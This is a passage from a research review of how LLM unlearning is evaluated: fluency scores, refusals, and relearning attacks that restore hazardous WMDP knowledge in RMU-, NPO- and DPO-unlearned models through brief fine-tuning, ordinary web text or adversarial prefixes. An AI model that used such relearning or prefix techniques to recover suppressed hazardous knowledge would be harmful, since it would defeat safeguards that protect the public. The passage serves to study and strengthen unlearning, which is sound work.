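Results on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies, show most clearly why fluency should be checked. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model forget 10 per cent of the biographies. When they asked the model what one invented author's parents did for a living, it wrote "always" over and over.

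The reply was scored on three of TOFU's measures. Probability is the likelihood the model assigns to the original answer. ROUGE-L is how much of that answer's wording the reply repeats in the same order. The truth ratio compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers, and it was inverted so that a lower value means more forgetting on all three measures. The collapsed model got a perfect score of 0.00 on each.

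NPO scored worse but wrote much better. When asked which language another invented author writes in, the NPO model replied "She mainly writes in English", the fact it was supposed to forget. Its scores of 0.06, 0.20 and 0.34 on this question, down from the original model's 0.98, 1.00 and 0.63, would suggest substantial forgetting. Li, Wang and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of one wording raises the probability of others, and the most likely of these are paraphrases.

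So the same measures passed a model that had collapsed and came close to passing one that had only changed its phrasing. To fix this, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* has a strong language model give each reply two scores from 0 to 5, one for being natural and logical and one for differing in meaning from the original answer. This is essentially MT-Bench's method applied to the forget questions, which MT-Bench doesn't cover. Both scores are needed because the repeated "always" should score well on difference in meaning, and the sentence about English should score well on being natural and logical.

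TOFU also has a stricter measure, a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's truth ratios differ from those of a model trained without the forgotten biographies. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass. Turani and colleagues found that a method called PDU passed easily on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a p-value of 0.58, but had a gibberish score of only 0.42 (higher is more fluent). Their own method, GUARD-IT, which leaves the weights alone and rotates the model's activations while it answers, scored 0.84. They were comparing rivals with their own work, but the PDU result is a problem for the test even without that comparison. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and when 1 per cent of the biographies are forgotten, there are few questions for detecting one.

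Combined scores have the same weakness. When an 8-billion-parameter model had to forget 5 per cent of the biographies, two versions of gradient difference beat GUARD-IT's score of 0.58 on the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. Their gibberish scores were 0.06 or less, meaning that nearly all the resulting models' replies about the forgotten authors were nonsense. Even with perfect forgetting, a model needs a utility of about 0.41 to exceed 0.58, so both models had kept a fair amount of ability on other questions.

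### Gibberish on the forgotten subject only

Researchers disagree about whether nonsense confined to the forgotten subject is a defect. Yao and colleagues trained with examples of what the model should not write but none of what it should write instead, and they argued that nonsense is the best anyone can expect from such training. They added that one harmful answer loses more trust than many good answers gain, and that giving no answer is better than inventing one.

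In experiments that made models forget a Harry Potter novel, the unlearned models produced nonsense mostly when continuing that book. Those continuations contained about one distinct token in every 140, while completions of other books got roughly the same quality score as before unlearning.

Li, Pan and colleagues similarly counted gibberish as resilience when they tested RMU. They ran an automated search for text that, added to a hazardous question, would make the model answer it, but the unlearned model kept producing gibberish. Their conclusion is fair as a statement about immediate safety, because an attacker can't use output such as a row of slashes.

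The ELM paper sets a higher standard, requiring the model to write fluently even about the subject it has lost, as a model that had never learned the subject would. One reason to prefer this standard is that nonsense shows an attacker where the model was edited. Turani and colleagues measured a related effect with five attacks that try to tell forgotten examples from ones the model never saw. Before unlearning, the attacks scored close to 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlearning with GUARD-IT brought four of them down to about 0.25, because it made the forgotten examples look less familiar than new ones. An attacker who knows this can reverse the predictions and score about 0.75.

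A model that writes nonsense about only one subject must be able to recognise that subject. Yao and colleagues nearly say so when they explain, in an experiment on false answers, that the model only has to learn which kind of question to respond to. They also warn that when forget and retain texts differ in format, the model can learn to react to the format instead of truly unlearning. A model that responds to such cues is suppressing knowledge that may still be intact.

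The strongest reason to check fluency is that gibberish is poor evidence that knowledge was removed. Jang and colleagues' filler text exposed the knowledge left in the ELM model, which still answered normally. The RMU model mostly didn't answer normally, and the same attacks couldn't show whether its knowledge had been removed or the model was damaged, because gibberish is consistent with either explanation. A fluent wrong answer would at least show that the model understood the question and could respond to it.

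Gibberish on hazardous prompts may not matter much to a company that serves a model through a website, except when a student asks a harmless question about vaccines and gets a string of slashes. It matters a great deal to anyone who claims that the knowledge was removed. Reporting fluency separately for general, adjacent and hazardous prompts would take little extra work and would show readers where the model's output breaks down.

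### Should the model say that it doesn't know?

Besides producing nonsense or a fluent error, an unlearned model can say that it doesn't know. *Unlearners Can Lie* argues that it should say so plainly, and keep saying so when asked again. On this view ELM's standard isn't enough, because a fluent wrong answer misleads the user. In the paper's example, an RMU model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks.

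Existing methods do badly by this standard. The paper tested unlearned models on open-ended versions of questions from WMDP's biology section, counted how often they declined to answer or expressed uncertainty, and then repeated the questions. It also added "I don't know" as a fifth option in the multiple-choice version.

| Model | Declined at first (%) | Declined both times (%) | Chose "I don't know" (%) |
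|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| RMU, then trained to say "I don't know" | 63.4 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| RMU with ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 | 7.2 |
| BLUR with ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 | 9.2 |

BLUR here is an unlearning method that shares its name with the benchmark. ReVa, the method the paper proposes, works like RMU but pushes activations on forget texts towards a direction associated with refusal. The researchers extracted this direction from 20 prompts that the RMU model had refused.

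Training a model to say "I don't know" is easy and gives little evidence of unlearning. One such method, applied without RMU, made the model decline many questions, but it still answered the multiple-choice versions well, so it still had the knowledge. When the method was applied after RMU, the model dropped more than half of its refusals when asked a second time.

The fifth option was an even less reliable measure. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO chose "I don't know" very often, but they chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when the experimenters put it in the same position. When the experimenters shuffled the options, NPO's rate fell to 19 per cent for "I don't know" and 18 per cent for the irrelevant sentence, against 20 per cent for guessing, so the models had been avoiding the first four positions. This casts doubt on the 94 per cent that Reisizadeh and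 colleagues found for NPO, though they ranked the options by the probability of their text instead of by letter, so position alone may not explain their result.

ReVa's refusals last longer, but they mostly don't extend to multiple-choice questions. The RMU model with ReVa declined 61 per cent of the open questions, but chose "I don't know" on only 7 per cent of the multiple-choice ones (last column of the table), slightly less often than RMU alone. If the model had some grasp of what it doesn't know, one would expect it to show this in both formats. It seems more likely that ReVa trained the model to refuse a subject in conversation.

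Another objection to stock refusals, raised by Liu and colleagues, is that a model that had never learned the subject would be unlikely to give one. Turani and colleagues tested refusals by instructing the model to refuse any question about the forgotten authors. The model still gave the correct answers nearly the same probability as before, and it failed TOFU's comparison with a retrained model (p = 0.003 on the 1 per cent split).

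"I don't know" is clearly better for a user than a string of slashes or an invented description of a drug. But it gives an evaluator only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a model that still has the knowledge can produce the same reply just as easily.

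## Relearning attacks as a test of whether knowledge is gone

An unlearned model that responds with refusals, fluent errors or rows of slashes may still have the knowledge in its weights. In a relearning attack, the evaluator tests for this by training the model a little further, sometimes on only a handful of texts, and then asking the test questions again.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose a model answered a question correctly before unlearning and gets it wrong afterwards. The evaluator then trains the model briefly on text unrelated to the answer, and the model gets the question right again. The training text didn't supply the answer, so the answer must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

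Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state this more exactly. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer (1948), the weights should look the same as they would in a world where the answer was 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Write $Y$ for the correct answer, $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after it. Removal then means that the mutual information between the two is zero,

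$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

so that someone who studied the unlearned weights would be no better at guessing $Y$.

Further training computes a new model from $U(\theta)$, the training text and some random numbers. If these together contain no information about $Y$, neither does the new model, and its accuracy on such questions can't rise above guessing. If it does, the information came from the weights or the text.

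An evaluator can conclude that a gain after relearning came from the weights only if the training text does not state or imply the tested answers, the answers are hard to guess, and the gain is in knowledge and not just in the ability to take the test. Someone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is, for example, can rule out most dates in a question about its history. RMU left Zephyr-7B unable to reply with a letter to most biology questions, so training that only restored the habit of answering would also raise its score. Even O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40 per cent on those questions, so a recovery from 30 to 40 per cent could reflect only a regained ability to take the test. A recovery to 60 per cent is much harder to explain that way.

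A relearning attack can show that knowledge is still in the model, but it can't show that the knowledge is gone. The attack may fail because the evaluator chose the wrong text, the wrong learning rate or too short a run, or because the model is too damaged to learn. Deeb and Roger also describe an unlearning method that would defeat their test by hiding each fact in a separate part of the network. Retraining on some facts would then uncover only those.

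### Four kinds of training text

Relearning experiments differ mainly in what the evaluator trains on, and that decides whether the model could simply have learned the facts afresh.

| Training text | Could it teach the tested facts? | Evidence from a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set itself | Yes, if the run is long enough | Weak, unless the text is far too short to contain the answers |
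| Related public text | Some of them, by implication | Good, if someone has checked the text against the questions |
| Other facts from the same set, independent of the tested ones | No, if they really are independent | Strong |
| Unrelated text | Hardly | Strong |

If a relearning attack recovers nothing, this is weakest as evidence that the knowledge is gone when the attack trains on unrelated text, because such training may leave the knowledge hidden. Independent facts from the unlearned set are better in this respect, because the unlearning hid them too, so training on them should undo whatever is hiding the rest.

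### A handful of examples

Li and colleagues had already found that RMU doesn't withstand training on the whole forget set. That shows little about removal, because their biology forget set included the research papers behind the test questions. Researchers have also counted how many training steps a model needs to regain its old accuracy. Deeb and Roger object that this count lacks a baseline. A model that needs 50 steps could be recovering old knowledge or learning it for the first time. Some safeguards also slow down training, which raises the count without removing any knowledge.

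Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, avoided the problem by retraining on very little text. They tested Zephyr-7B after RMU, after NPO with a retain term, and after DPO (direct preference optimisation), which they used only to train the model to refuse hazardous questions, not to unlearn. They retrained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

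| WMDP biology accuracy (original model: 64.4) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After 5 examples from the forget set (best result) | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Five examples raised the RMU model's score by 32.5 points, or about 414 more correct answers. Five examples can't contain the answers to 414 questions, so the model must have known most of those answers already.

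The result with ten examples, in the last row, is often cited as the main finding. Łucki and colleagues call these examples "unrelated", but "related but harmless" would be more accurate because they come from WMDP's retain set, which covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology. The result still counts against RMU, since ten passages of general biology can't teach 400 hazardous facts. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 2 points. With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models recovered completely.

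The NPO result is less clear at this scale. After five examples the model scored 47.4 per cent, only about 7 points above what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored without the knowledge. Most of that gain could come from the model recovering its ability to take the test. The ten-example run and the full recovery after 1,000 examples are stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there.

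Ten examples recovered 92 per cent of what the RMU model had lost, compared with 80 per cent for the DPO model, which had only learned to refuse, and 66 per cent for the NPO model. RMU was therefore easier to undo than ordinary refusal training, which should worry anyone who proposes unlearning as an improvement on refusals.

### Public articles on the same subject

An attacker who wants hazardous knowledge probably doesn't have the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether retraining on harmless public text could restore the knowledge instead. They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, found public articles related to each of 15 test questions, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge from them. They made sure that none of this text directly answered a test question. After retraining,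 they asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 10.

Relearning raised the score of one model unlearned with gradient ascent from 1.27 to 6.2. When Hu and colleagues did the unlearning with LoRA on Zephyr-7B, the original model scored 5.92. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lowered the score to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning on the public text raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20. Hu and colleagues concluded that unlearning is easier to reverse when it changes only a few parameters.

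These marks are weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than they seem, because the judge marked the quality of the answer. A score near 1 probably means the model was writing nonsense. In one published example, the original model's reply opened with a disclaimer and stayed fairly general, but still got 8. A model could therefore gain several points by relearning how to write a paragraph about viruses, without recovering any hazardous facts.

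Their other experiments avoid this problem because each has one right answer. In one, they made Phi-1.5, a small open model, unlearn 200 questions and answers about TOFU's invented authors, then retrained it on material about one author that never named a particular book. The model then produced the book's title. In another, they made a Llama-2-7B model unlearn Harry Potter, then retrained it on passages from the novels that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger", and it could name her again. Where the unlearning had been light, they recovered the missing words more than 70 per cent of the time. Recovery became harder as the unlearning went on. On TOFU, the success rate also fell when they retrained for more than 40 steps, so an evaluator who tries only one length of run could miss the effect.

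Hu and colleagues showed why this happens with a toy experiment. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise strings of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark" several times, then unlearned the strings until the model stopped producing the pair. Next they retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model became more likely to write "Mark" after "Anthony" anyway. Unlearning had made both names improbable without breaking the link between them, so raising the probability of one raised the probability of the other. After 17 retraining steps, the model completed the pair 100 per cent of the time if the original text had contained it seven times, 23 per cent of the time if it had contained it three times, and never if it had contained it once.

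Recovery depended heavily on the kind of text. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, a list of women's names 20 per cent of the time, and gibberish 9 per cent. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish.

Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions about the unlearned subject, especially when they knew which layer RMU had changed, but they couldn't get it to finish sentences about the subject again. A test that used only one of these formats would miss this difference.

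### Ordinary web text

A model that recovers unlearned knowledge after training on general text is unlikely to have learned it from that text. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used LLMU and RMU to unlearn WMDP from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then trained the models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. When trained on a second dataset, which covered all of biology, the models usually recovered completely within 100 steps.

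| WMDP biology accuracy | Original | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |

The scores after unlearning are below 25 per cent because Doshi and Stickland gave no credit when the model failed to pick an option. This scoring makes the recovery look more dramatic than it was. The Llama model unlearned with LLMU scored 3 per cent overall, but it was right 59 per cent of the time when it did pick an option. Much of its knowledge was therefore visible before any retraining.

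The last column gives another reason to think the web pages did not teach the models biology. All four models saw the same kind of web text, and each returned to within 2 points of its own original score, which was 66 per cent for Zephyr and 71 per cent for Llama. If the pages had been teaching biology, there would be no reason for each model's score to stop so close to its old level. All four cybersecurity scores also ended within a point of the original.

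Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning adds something like a filter that stops the model from answering hazardous questions, and that ordinary training removes the filter. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also reports that brief training on unrelated data can restore a model's original behaviour, and studies the same question in models that go through several rounds of unlearning.

This seems to conflict with the toy experiment, where gibberish did almost nothing. The set-ups differ in many ways, including the length of the run and whether the model had to write a particular word or just choose a letter. The subject of the text may also matter less than it seems. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that syntax, the form of the sentences, drives these recoveries. That would fit the failure of the Japanese text in Hu and colleagues' experiment, although changing the language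 changes much more than the syntax. If the paper is right, evaluators should retrain on text with several different sentence forms before they conclude that nothing comes back.

### Some facts to train on, others to test

Deeb and Roger's design most directly addresses the worry that retraining teaches the model the facts afresh. They choose facts where knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another, such as when Juan Carlos became king of Spain and when Pac-Man came out. They unlearn all of them and split them at random into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$. The attacker retrains the model on $T$, and the evaluator measures accuracy on $V$.

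WMDP wasn't suitable as it stood, because some questions are near duplicates and others test a skill with the same template, so Deeb and Roger filtered its biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. They built three more sets: dated twentieth-century events, called Years; MMLU subjects grouped so that the groups share little; and randomly generated birth years for invented people. In every case $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. They ran unlearning on plain sentences, then retrained and tested on multiple-choice questions, since a method that removes a fact should remove it in any format.

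They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on texts that state each question's wrong answers as if they were true. To limit damage, they counted an unlearned model only if its accuracy on the retain set had fallen by no more than 5 per cent of its original value, so a model that started at 60 per cent could fall to 57.

Their measure, the recovery rate, is

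$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

Retraining the original model as well is a sensible precaution, because any gain from practice with multiple-choice questions then appears in both scores and mostly cancels out.

For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. This rate includes correct guesses, so it overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 80 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean an accuracy of about 70 per cent. Subtracting the 25 per cent expected from guessing from both scores leaves about 83 per cent of the original's knowledge.

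Deeb and Roger chose the best of six learning rates and the best of six passes through the data by accuracy on $V$, which slightly overstates the attack's success. They estimated the sampling uncertainty at no more than about 5.5 points. Both effects are far too small to explain the result. When they loosened the limit on damage to 10, 30 and finally 100 per cent, retraining still often recovered the facts in models that had lost much of their general ability.

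Two controls make the design more credible. First, they retrained a model that had never seen the random birth years, and its best score was 31.2 per cent. That is a little above chance, as expected from the best of many attempts, and it confirms that the facts in $T$ don't teach the facts in $V$. Second, they deliberately hid some facts in a model. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 per cent right. They then unlearned some of the years by training only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be in the first half. The unlearned model scored 35 per cent on the forgotten people and 82 per cent on the others. Retraining quickly raised its score on the forgotten people to 83 per cent.

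The general result had one exception, when Deeb and Roger taught the birth years by ordinary fine-tuning, so that any layer could change, and then unlearned them. RMU still hid the facts without removing them, but the recovery rate was under 35 per cent for both gradient difference and wrong-answer training. If the original model scored close to 100 per cent, that is about what the never-taught model got. These two methods may therefore have removed the facts, or hidden them too well for retraining to recover.

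That matters for TOFU because a model also has to learn its invented facts by fine-tuning. Methods may look more robust there than they would on knowledge from a model's original training. Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of this kind, as they acknowledge in the post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, although the result held across several runs. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported the opposite. They had accidentally given some invented people several birth years in that dataset, and the result changed when they fixed the error after a reviewer's question.

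The design works only for facts that are independent of one another, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as writing code, where practice on some tasks helps with others. Much hazardous knowledge is probably more like a skill than a set of independent facts.

### Methods that claim to resist relearning

The 2024 experiments mainly used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. Most of the unlearning methods they tested weren't designed to withstand retraining. An exception was RepNoise, a safeguard that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths on a RepNoise model and eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Several newer unlearning methods also aim to resist retraining.

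Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train a model to reply "No idea" to the forget questions, using a bounded loss called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the model gives the first token of "No idea" a probability of one in a thousand, this loss has a gradient of about 0.007 with respect to the model's outputs, compared with about 2 for the more common KL loss. The model therefore changes less at the beginning of training and loses less of its general ability.

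The test of JensUn, an unlearning method, used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 questions about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Challenger disaster. A fact counts as remembered if the model gives it in answer to any of several rewordings of the question, and by that standard the original model remembered 76 per cent. The unlearned models were then retrained, either on unrelated text or on the retain set, which asks about other details of the same subjects.

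| Method | Unlearning steps | Remembered after unlearning (%) | After unrelated text (%) | After the retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| | 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| RMU | 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

After 400 steps of unlearning, JensUn resisted both kinds of retraining, and the model still wrote about as well as the original in a judge's comparisons. That is much better than gradient difference, which looked nearly perfect before retraining. But the main results on these questions use the default of 200 steps, and at that setting JensUn resisted retraining on the retain set no better than RMU did. Singh and colleagues write that RMU's 23 per cent would be unacceptable for a company that provides models, and the same judgement applies to their own default model.

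They also gave the attacker part of the forget set. After 200 steps of retraining on two of the five subjects, the model correctly answered 5 per cent of the questions about the other three, and after 1,000 steps 15 per cent. If the subjects have equal numbers of questions, that is a rise from three correct answers out of 60 to nine. The numbers are small, but the retraining text concerned different events, so the increase suggests that some facts were still in the weights. A model trained to reply "No idea" is also hard to test this way, because the retraining has to overcome that reply before it can reveal any remaining knowledge.

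*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* added a component called MCU to RMU and several other existing methods to make them more resistant to relearning. This lowered accuracy after retraining on WMDP and on Years. The paper also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique meant to find weights where small changes have little effect. It helped a little in some settings, but inconsistently, and it often reduced general ability.

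*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, tests relearning on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set, so that the retrained model can be attacked in the same way as the unlearned ones. The forget set consisted of unusual pictures from one class, such as odd-looking aeroplanes, because a model will usually classify typical pictures correctly whether or not it has seen them. After unlearning, accuracy on the unusual pictures was about 50 per cent, the same as for the model trained without them. After further training on the retain set alone, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent for many of the unlearning methods but stayed at about 50 per cent for the model that had never seen the pictures.

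Siddiqui and colleagues found that the models that resisted retraining had moved further from the original weights. Unlearned models were easier to restore when every model on the straight line between the old and new weights also worked well. So the team designed methods that push the weights away from their starting point, and the resulting models resisted retraining much better. The idea is plausible for language models too, but optimising distance is risky, because gradient ascent also moves the weights a long way and destroys the model. Siddiqui and colleagues guard against this by also reporting accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but that check is much simpler for a picture classifier than for a language model.

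### If the attacker can't retrain the model

Someone who uses a model through a website can't run these experiments on it. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests assume an attacker who has the weights, whereas RMU's designers assumed a user who doesn't. A company that keeps its weights private could reasonably say that a relearning attack tests for a threat it doesn't face.

Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making the knowledge hard enough to reach, which is a weaker property than removal. But they argue that "hard enough" is difficult to measure, because testers can only try the jailbreaks they know, and a model that resists those may fail against a new one. Removal avoids this problem because no prompt can bring out knowledge that isn't in the weights.

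The RMU results support them. Łucki and colleagues modified the kind of automated search that had failed in Li and colleagues' tests. They used it to find text that, when placed before the questions, raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9 to 53.9 per cent without changing its weights. They needed the weights to find the text, but not to use it. However, the model's written replies were often wrong and overconfident, so its multiple-choice score overstated how helpful it would be.

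Keeping the weights private doesn't always prevent retraining. Hu and colleagues note that some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, though they concede that if the company filters the retrained model, relearning alone might not be enough for an attacker. The developer can also undo the unlearning by accident. If 100 steps on ordinary web pages can restore what a model had lost, any routine update after the unlearning might do the same. A developer who relies on unlearning should therefore test the model again after the last round of training, even if no customer will ever retrain it.

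The objection does not apply to published weights, but unlearning has another limit there. An attacker with the weights and a good collection of hazardous papers can teach the model the subject from scratch, however much was removed. Deeb and Roger therefore separate the question of how hard it is to reteach a model from the question of whether the knowledge is still there. The number of steps or examples needed to restore the model can measure the first, and retraining on independent facts is designed to test the second. They recommend that anyone proposing an unlearning method state whether it is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to reach.

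## When a relearning test misreads a damaged model

Any conclusion from a relearning attack assumes that the model could still learn, and still take a test, when the attack began.

A relearning test can give a misleading result for a wrecked model in two ways. The model may be unable to learn anything from a short training run, so its score stays at chance and it looks resistant to relearning, whatever its weights contain. Or the extra training may repair the model, so that it answers questions on every subject again, including hazardous biology, and it looks as if its biology knowledge in particular had only been suppressed.

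### Collapsed models that regained nothing

Ataee and Triantafillou give the clearest case of the first error. Their evaluation framework, TRIAGE, covers twelve unlearning methods and four language models. They compare the forget texts with adjacent texts, such as general bioscience papers or ordinary programming texts, and with generic texts from Wikipedia.

For each kind of text they measure how much unlearning changed the model's sensitivity to its own weights. With $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$ for the prediction loss on text $x$, the sensitivity of weight $\theta_i$ on a collection of texts $C$ is

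$$F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2 .$$

A large value means that a small change to this weight would alter the loss on these texts a lot. Statisticians know the quantity as the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information. Putting the values for all the measured weights into one long list $F$ gives the relative change from the original weights $\theta$ to the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

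$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\lVert F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times 100\% .$$

A selective method should produce a large change on the forget texts and a small one on the adjacent and generic texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU's changes were 7.05 per cent on the forget texts, 6.04 per cent on the adjacent texts and 0.24 per cent on the generic texts. RMU therefore had little effect on general text but disturbed harmless biology and programming almost as much as its target.

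Ataee and Triantafillou sort each unlearned model into one of four classes by applying these rules in order.

| Class | Rule | Methods in this class on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Every change is below 1.5% | ATU, Obliviate, RSV |
| Globally destructive | The change on generic text exceeds 1% and is at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, SPUL, LoKU+FILA |
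| Partially localised | The forget texts changed more than the adjacent texts | RMU |
| Collateral dominant | The adjacent texts changed at least as much as the forget texts | Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO |

They then attacked every one of these models except SPUL's by training it on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes in batches of four, or about 63 steps. The table shows how many points each model had lost on WMDP, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and how many it regained. The losses are calculated from the published accuracies, and the last column is accuracy on the MMLU subjects outside biology and computer security.

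| Llama-3.1-8B | Points lost on WMDP | Points regained | General accuracy, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three no-ops | at most 0.4 | at most 0.6 | 66 → 67 |
| RMU | 27.6 | 27.4 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 30.8 | 30.2 | 61.4 → 64.6 |
| NPO | 16.8 | 15.9 | 62.9 → 64.7 |
| SimNPO | 18.3 | 17.3 | 60.8 → 65.1 |
| DPO | 5.3 | 5.9 | 64.1 → 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.4 | 0.0 | 26.8 → 28.7 |
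| Gradient difference | 31.4 | 0.2 | 24.0 → 25.7 |
| LoKU+FILA | 33.6 | 1.2 | 25.3 → 25.9 |

RMU merely hides knowledge, since the model regained nearly everything it had lost while its general accuracy held steady. An evaluator who saw only the first two columns of figures would also conclude that gradient ascent removes knowledge, but the results don't support this, because that model could no longer answer questions about anything.

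The no-ops also regained almost nothing, but in their case because they had lost almost nothing. A small gain in a relearning test can therefore come from a model that unlearning barely changed, one that it broke, or one that really has lost the knowledge.

The collapsed models' answers no longer seem to depend on the questions. The gradient-ascent and gradient-difference models each got exactly 314 of the 1,273 biology questions right, 528 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions and 47 of MMLU's 166 virology questions. Because all three totals match, both models were probably giving a single letter to nearly every question. After the attack, the gradient-ascent model's two WMDP scores were the same to three decimal places.

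Perplexity indicates how badly these models were damaged. It measures how well the unlearned model predicts ordinary text it didn't generate, so repetitive output can't improve the score. On the forget texts, the gradient-ascent model's perplexity was about $10^{72}$ times the original's. Since perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, the average loss rose by $72\times\ln 10\approx 166$. Unlearning had run for up to 500 steps, while the attack had only 63 steps at the same learning rate to undo it. An attack that short may be too weak for a model this damaged. But RMU also trained for 500 steps, at five times that learning rate, and was easily reversed, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

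Partial damage is harder to spot than complete collapse. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, gradient difference lowered WMDP accuracy to about 26 per cent, and the relearning attack recovered nothing. General accuracy fell from 54.5 to 40.2 per cent, so the model kept about half of its above-chance ability. An evaluator who accepts that much loss could present this as successful removal with some side effects. The Fisher measure suggests general damage instead, because the change on generic text was more than three times the change on the forget texts, but it can't rule out that some biology knowledge was permanently lost.

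### How much weight TRIAGE can bear

An ordinary MMLU score separates the collapsed models from the others as well as the Fisher measure does, and it takes far less work to obtain. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four globally destructive methods left general accuracy between 24 and 27 per cent, and no other method left it below 60.

The measure could add more by comparing the forget texts with the adjacent texts, but the results of that comparison don't match the test scores. DPO's change on the adjacent texts was 17.8 per cent, more than twice its change on the forget texts, yet accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6 per cent of its original value. Across the twelve methods, the gap between the forget and adjacent changes had almost no correlation with the corresponding gap in accuracy ($r=-0.13$). Ataee and Triantafillou accept that the measure may register internal changes that have no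 effect on behaviour, or that the questions may miss real damage. The adjacent test is also small. Its accuracies move in steps of 2.5 points for biology and 5 for cybersecurity, which suggests 40 and 20 questions.

They also report that models with a larger change on the forget texts regained more in the attack (a rank correlation of 0.65 over eleven models). But every model that hadn't collapsed regained at least 95 per cent of what it had lost, so the size of the gain mostly reflects how far unlearning had lowered the score.

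The framework as a whole has other limits, and it comes from a single preprint. Ataee and Triantafillou chose the cut-off of 0.75 based on their own results, which had a gap between 0.66 and 0.85, but other models might score within that gap. They ran the attack at a single, deliberately mild setting. Nobody knows where in a model's weights a piece of knowledge sits, so the measure's results can't be checked against a known answer. Sensitivity may change because the knowledge was removed, because it was suppressed, or because the model now uses different weights for it.

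The classes also describe particular runs, not methods. For example, RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, but collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. The Qwen results are puzzling because ten of the twelve unlearned versions scored between 82.8 and 83.1 per cent on WMDP biology, slightly above the untouched model's 81.5, although the NPO version's sensitivity on the biology forget texts had changed by 13 per cent. Perhaps the larger model loses nothing from these updates, or perhaps something went wrong in the accuracy test.

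### Models that the attack repairs

Gradient ascent and gradient difference both badly damaged Zephyr-7B and left it with nearly the same accuracy. Both unlearned models scored 24.7 per cent on WMDP biology and 24.3 per cent on cybersecurity, and their accuracy on general questions fell from 60.4 per cent to about 26 per cent. After the same relearning attack, the gradient-difference model regained 0.3 points on WMDP, while the gradient-ascent model regained 16.5 points, more than half of what it had lost.

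The WMDP score alone can't show whether that gain is recovered hazardous knowledge or the model learning to read questions again. If its general accuracy also rose, the attack repaired the model, but if general accuracy stayed near 26 per cent, the gain was specific to the forget set.

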